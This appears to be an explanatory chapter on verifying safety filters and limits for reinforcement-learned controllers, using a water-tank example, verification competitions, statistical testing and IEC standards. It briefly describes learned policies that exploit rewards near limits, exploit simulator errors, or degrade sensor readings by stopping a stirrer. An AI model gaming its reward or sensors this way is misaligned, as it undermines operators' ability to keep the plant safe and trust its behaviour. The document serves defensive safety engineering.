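Some policies trained with a safety filter learn to need fewer corrections. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which trained a planner for a drifting car, the filter made heavy corrections early in training and fewer later. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and operation so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains through a filter and leaves safety out of the task reward. This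 avoids having to balance safety against task performance, but the policy is not directly rewarded for proposing safe commands.

How often a policy relies on its safety filter probably depends on where its reward is highest. Yun and colleagues' quadrotor earned more by flying closer to a path above the ceiling, so its best strategy was to fly right at the ceiling. A controller rewarded for every extra degree in a water tank would likewise keep the water close to the 80 °C limit, where a thermometer reading 5 degrees low is enough to break it. If the controller were rewarded for holding the water at 60 °C instead, the filter would rarely act, and the same fault would only heat the water to 65 °C. But a filter that rarely acts can also stop working without anyone noticing, so engineers have to test it deliberately.

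## How are safe limits verified, and what does a proof cover?

A safety filter that rarely acts provides almost no evidence of whether it works, so engineers need other reasons to trust it. These can come from a mathematical proof, a large number of tests, or both.

### A proof for the tank

Suppose that draughts and inflows can change the tank's temperature by up to 0.5 °C a minute in either direction. With water at T and a heater command of u, the next temperature is at most

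0.9T + 2 + 0.1u + 0.5

With the heater off, water at 80 °C falls to at most 74.5 °C, and cooler water ends up lower still. At every temperature up to 80 °C, at least one command therefore keeps the limit. A filter that passes only such commands allows

u ≤ 775 − 9T

which is 91 at 76 °C and 55 at 80 °C. If the water starts at or below 80 °C, it is still there a minute later, and the same argument then applies to the next minute, and so on without end. The temperatures up to 80 °C are an invariant set, whatever the policy commands.

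The calculation has to include the disturbance. The barrier filter that allowed 180 − 1.5T leaves it out. If a faulty policy always commanded full power and the inflow added 0.5 °C every minute, that filter would let the water rise to 82 °C.

A delay changes the proof more. If commands take effect a minute late, the state has to include the pending command, because a command of 100 already under way at 76 °C will break the limit whatever the filter does next. The safe pairs of temperature T and pending command p are those with

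T ≤ 80 and 9T + p ≤ 775

From any such pair, the next temperature is at most 80 °C. A new command of 0 then gives at most 9 × 80 + 0 = 720, which is below 775, so the filter can always pass a safe command. The pair of 76 °C and 100 gives 784, which is outside the set, so the filter has to act earlier to avoid such pairs. At 71 °C with 100 under way, the water could reach 76.4 °C, so the filter may pass a new command of at most 87.

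Each additional minute of delay adds another pending command to the state, which is one reason proofs for real plants quickly become too large to do by hand.

### Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates and reachable sets

The proof above covers every policy because the filter corrects them all. Engineers can also try to prove that one frozen policy is safe without the filter. Suppose the tank has no delay and its policy commands 40 + 4(60 − T), limited to between 0 and 100.

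A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. The squared error is one for this policy. Without disturbances, the policy halves a small error each minute, which cuts the squared error to a quarter. With disturbances of 0.5 °C, the squared error still falls whenever the error is more than 1 °C, so the water ends up within about a degree of the setpoint. The function also shows that the range from 40 to 80 °C is an invariant set. The squared error there is at most 400 and never rises above that under this policy, so water that starts in the range stays in it.

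A *barrier certificate* proves only that the policy keeps the plant within the safe limit. It is a function that is zero or more at every starting state, negative past the safe limit, and unable to turn negative in any step the plant can take under the policy. For the tank, 80 − T works, because water at or below 80 °C is at most 74.5 °C a minute later. The certificate shows that the policy's own commands are safe, whereas the control barrier function in a filter shows that some safe command exists. It doesn't show that the water ever gets warm, since a heater that stays off has the same certificate.

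*Reachability analysis* calculates the range of states the plant could be in after each step. For example, water that starts anywhere between 40 and 80 °C is between 47.5 and 74.5 °C after a minute. The new range lies inside the old one, so the water stays between 40 and 80 °C for ever. If the range never falls back inside the starting range, the result covers only the calculated period.

A neural network makes all three harder, because its formula has thousands of terms. Most verifiers replace the formula with simpler bounds. A common building block, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input x can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the output is at least 0 and at most the straight line 0.75(x + 1). The verifier passes such bounds through the network layer by layer. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the input range, or treats the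 two cases of a ReLU separately, and computes new bounds for each part.

Engineers often train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function or barrier certificate. The verifier then searches the region for any state that violates the required condition. If it finds one, they can add that state to the training data and repeat the process.

Reachability analysis also has to keep the bounds tight over repeated passes through the feedback loop. Suppose the tank is between 55 and 65 °C, so the policy's command is between 20 and 60. A crude calculation treats these two ranges as independent, so it pairs the hottest water with the highest command, which the policy never does. It predicts a range of 53.5 to 66.5 °C for the next step, when the true range without disturbances is 57.5 to 62.5 °C. By the sixth minute, the calculated range extends past 80 °C, while the actual temperature is within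 0.1 °C of 60 °C. Better tools tighten the bounds by keeping a formula that links the command to the state and by splitting the starting range into small boxes.

### What the tools can handle

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes verifying a trained network from verifying a control system, where the specification concerns the plant's states. The two kinds of verification have scaled to systems of very different sizes.

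*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists benchmarks for verifying networks alone. The largest network has 138 million parameters and classifies images, and the task is to determine whether small changes to an image's pixels can alter its label. The benchmarks closest to plant control use far smaller networks. One benchmark, a Lyapunov proof for a quadrotor flying in two dimensions, has 275 parameters. The networks in a set of learned certificates for control systems have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and 2 to 6 inputs.

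*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four reachability tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 plants with neural controllers, running every tool on the same hardware. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Plant | States | Hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | all four proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
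| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s | three proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes, JuliaReach undecided |
| Robot passing an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach in 135 s, CORA in 412 s, JuliaReach failed |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | all four proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
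| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | unsolved |

Controllers in the competition had at most a thousand neurons, 12 inputs and 6 commands, while the learned controller for the TCV tokamak had 92 measurements and 19 commands. The proofs also cover only seconds of operation from a limited set of starting states. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the range of starting states into 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach could prove the result only for a range a hundred times narrower in each direction.

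Small systems can also be hard to verify. The docking spacecraft has four states and simple dynamics, and its simulated runs look stable, but the range CORA calculates explodes, as the crude range for the tank did. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, in which the permitted speed depends non-linearly on the distance from the target. Robust training, which updates the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points, cut CORA's time for the robot from 412 seconds to 2. An engineer who intends to prove something about a policy therefore has reason to plan for the proof before training.

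Since 2025, JuliaReach has become several times faster on some plants, but the list of solved and unsolved problems has barely changed.

Verifiers are software, so they can also be wrong. In Kaulen and colleagues' competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Every network in one set of problems violated its specification, with the violations hidden where standard searches tend to miss them. A tool that classifies one of those networks as safe probably has a bug.

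### A guarantee that rests on a learned backup

Yun and colleagues avoid calculating an invariant set for the whole plant. They combine a filter with a learned backup controller, and this combination needs a separate proof only for a small region around a steady state. It had no violations in simulated tests.

For the tank, this region could be 59 to 61 °C. During training, the backup receives a reward of β^N, with β a little below 1, if it reaches the region safely after N steps, and zero if it breaks a limit first. It therefore learns to prioritize arriving safely over arriving quickly. The tank's backup could turn the heater off when the water is above the region, which cools it from 80 °C to 59.4 °C in four minutes.

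The states from which the backup safely reaches the small region within a fixed time form an invariant set, because after the plant follows the backup for one step, the rest of the path is still safe and still ends in that region. Nobody has to write this set down, because the filter simulates the backup at every step. An allowed command always exists because the backup's own command keeps the plant on a safe path, just as turning off the heater always did in the tank proof.

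The resulting theorem holds for any task policy, including an untrained one. Its conditions are stricter than its name suggests:

- The plant starts inside the set.
- The filter has exact equations for the plant, with no random disturbances, and the commands enter those equations linearly.
- The filter checks the simulated path at separate moments, so safety between them depends on smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate.

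The theorem would not cover even the tank's disturbances of half a degree a minute. Yun and colleagues argue that some such knowledge is necessary, because without it "formal guarantees for a policy are generally impossible". They leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

The method's main advantage is that it scales well. The vehicle has three state variables, so its learned backup could be checked on a grid of 4.9 million points. The quadrotor has ten, and a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10²⁰ points. In a separate study of the vehicle with a longer backup time, the learned set covered 98% of the largest possible invariant set, measured on a cross-section at one speed. When two walls were added to the ceiling that limited the quadrotor's flight, the number of inequalities the filter had to satisfy rose from 110 to 312, while the time per decision rose from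 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. All 10,000 test flights stayed within the limits.

### Counting runs without a violation

When a plant is too large or too poorly known for a proof, engineers can run the controller many times and count violations. Suppose the true rate is one violation in 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent runs is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a controller completes 3,000 runs without a violation, its violation rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation.

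The result applies to runs drawn from the same conditions as the test. If every test of the tank took place in a room at 20 °C, the count is weak evidence about what would happen in a heatwave. The runs also have to be independent, so 3,000 consecutive minutes of one run can't be treated as 3,000 separate runs.

The relevant sample size depends on whether the question is about one policy or the training method. Yun and colleagues trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes. If a policy had no violations in those episodes, its violation rate is probably below 0.3%. But for someone who plans to train a new policy with the same method, the sample is only ten training runs. Even if all ten produced policies with no violations in testing, up to about a quarter of future training runs could produce a policy that has some.

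Tests without safety violations also don't show whether a method is guaranteed to be safe or was only lucky. In the same tests, a large penalty kept the vehicle as safe as the proven filter did, but the penalty occasionally failed on the quadrotor.

The arithmetic behind this kind of testing holds even for a policy that finds rare exploits, provided the policy is frozen and the test conditions match real operation. But training in a simulator steers a policy towards states where simulated results are better than real ones would be, and a test in the same simulator contains the same error. No number of runs will reveal that the simulator lacks the heater breaker. If the policy keeps learning after the test, the count applies only to the version tested.

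A test provides weaker evidence of safety when engineers also use it to choose among many policies. Suppose they test 50 policies, each with a true violation rate of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs without a violation, so two or three will probably pass, and the engineers will install one of them. They need to test the policy they choose again on a fresh set of runs.

When failures are rare, deliberately searching for them helps more than doing more random runs. CORA, for example, first simulates runs to look for a violation and attempts a proof only if it finds none. All three tools run on the competition's airplane controller showed in under 7 seconds that it breaks its limits. JuliaReach did so by starting every variable at its highest permitted value, a combination that random sampling would almost never pick. Failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none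 exists, as the networks with hidden violations show.

### Safety standards and commissioning

Industrial plants have long had formal rules for equipment that prevents accidents. IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for safety functions built from electronics and software, and IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016) applies the same approach to process plants. Engineers list the hazards, decide how often each can be allowed to occur, and work out how reliable the protection has to be. They must then design, test, maintain and document the protection to meet that requirement, and keep it sufficiently independent of the ordinary controller.

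The reward can affect how reliable the interlock has to be, even though the interlock doesn't use the reward. The standards grade reliability in safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. A protective function that is needed no more than once a year must fail fewer than 1 in 10 times at SIL 1, and fewer than 1 in 100 at SIL 2. Suppose the owner accepts overheating once in 500 years. If a policy rewarded for holding the setpoint would overheat the water once in ten years without protection, the interlock may fail at most once in every 50 times it is needed, which calls for SIL 1. If a policy rewarded for hotter water would overheat it once a year, the interlock may fail at most once in 500 times, which calls for SIL 2.

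A function that is needed more often, or that runs continuously, as a filter that checks every command does, has a limit on dangerous failures per hour instead. Even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing this only by running the filter would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years. This is a strong argument for giving the safety function to a simple device that engineers can analyse part by part.

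For AI, the main document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls (such as an ordinary thermostat interlock on a heater run by a learned policy), and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. According to Nemko, a testing and certification company, the report offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements.

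Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements as a new project in May 2024. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the part on guidance keeps the same three uses of AI. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

Whichever standard applies, engineers normally hand a plant over to a new controller in stages. For the tank, they would first test the interlock by manually heating the water until it trips, and check the thermometer against a second one at 60 and 80 °C. The policy would then run in the background, calculating commands that have no effect while the PID controller keeps heating the water. This reveals wiring mistakes and absurd commands, but not how the policy would perform at the temperatures its own commands would produce, because the PID controller is still controlling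 the temperature.

Next, the policy could control the heater within a narrow range, such as 30 to 50. Even with the worst steady disturbance, a command of 50 heats the water to no more than 75 °C, so simple arithmetic is enough to show that this stage is safe. The engineers would widen the range as records accumulate, with an operator present and the PID controller ready to take over. They would repeat some of these steps after every retraining.

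As precautions, the LIGO team ran trials on a smaller prototype, and the DIII-D team had a backup controller that could stay on.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof holds only for the equations it starts from. In Sasaki and colleagues' competition, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its safe range and keeps it there, while another tool, immrax, showed that the same controller fails. The results differed because the three tools modeled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, whereas immrax can only model one that responds continuously. Both results can be correct, but only the one whose timing matches the installed hardware is useful.

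A safety proof can also depend on assumptions about people. Two tools proved an aircraft collision-avoidance system safe from one initial descent rate if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations. Both found a violation from the same start if the pilot always chose the worst permitted acceleration.

The tank's proof assumes a room at 20 °C, so it doesn't hold on a hot day. Engineers can widen the assumed range of disturbances to include hot days, but the filter then acts earlier.

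The proof also treats the thermometer reading as the true temperature. An error of known size is easy to include. If the thermometer is accurate to 1 °C, the filter can add a degree to each reading before calculating the highest safe command. But this allowance fails if the policy can change the error, for example by stopping a stirrer so that the thermometer no longer measures the water temperature correctly.

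A proof also doesn't cover limits that nobody wrote down. Suppose the tank has a glass lining that cracks if the water warms by more than 5 °C in a minute. Full power from a cold start warms the water by 10 °C in a minute, so the lining would crack even though the proof for the 80 °C limit still holds. Yun and colleagues' quadrotor provably stays under its ceiling, but the ceiling is the only limit in the main task, so the proof doesn't rule out hitting the ground.

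A policy that stays within the limits can still run the plant badly. It can switch the heater on and off every minute, waste energy, or leave the water at room temperature, and the proof of the 80 °C limit remains valid. A Lyapunov proof based on the temperature error would rule out leaving the water at room temperature. That proof could still hold for a policy that wears out the heater, because the Lyapunov function doesn't include heater wear.
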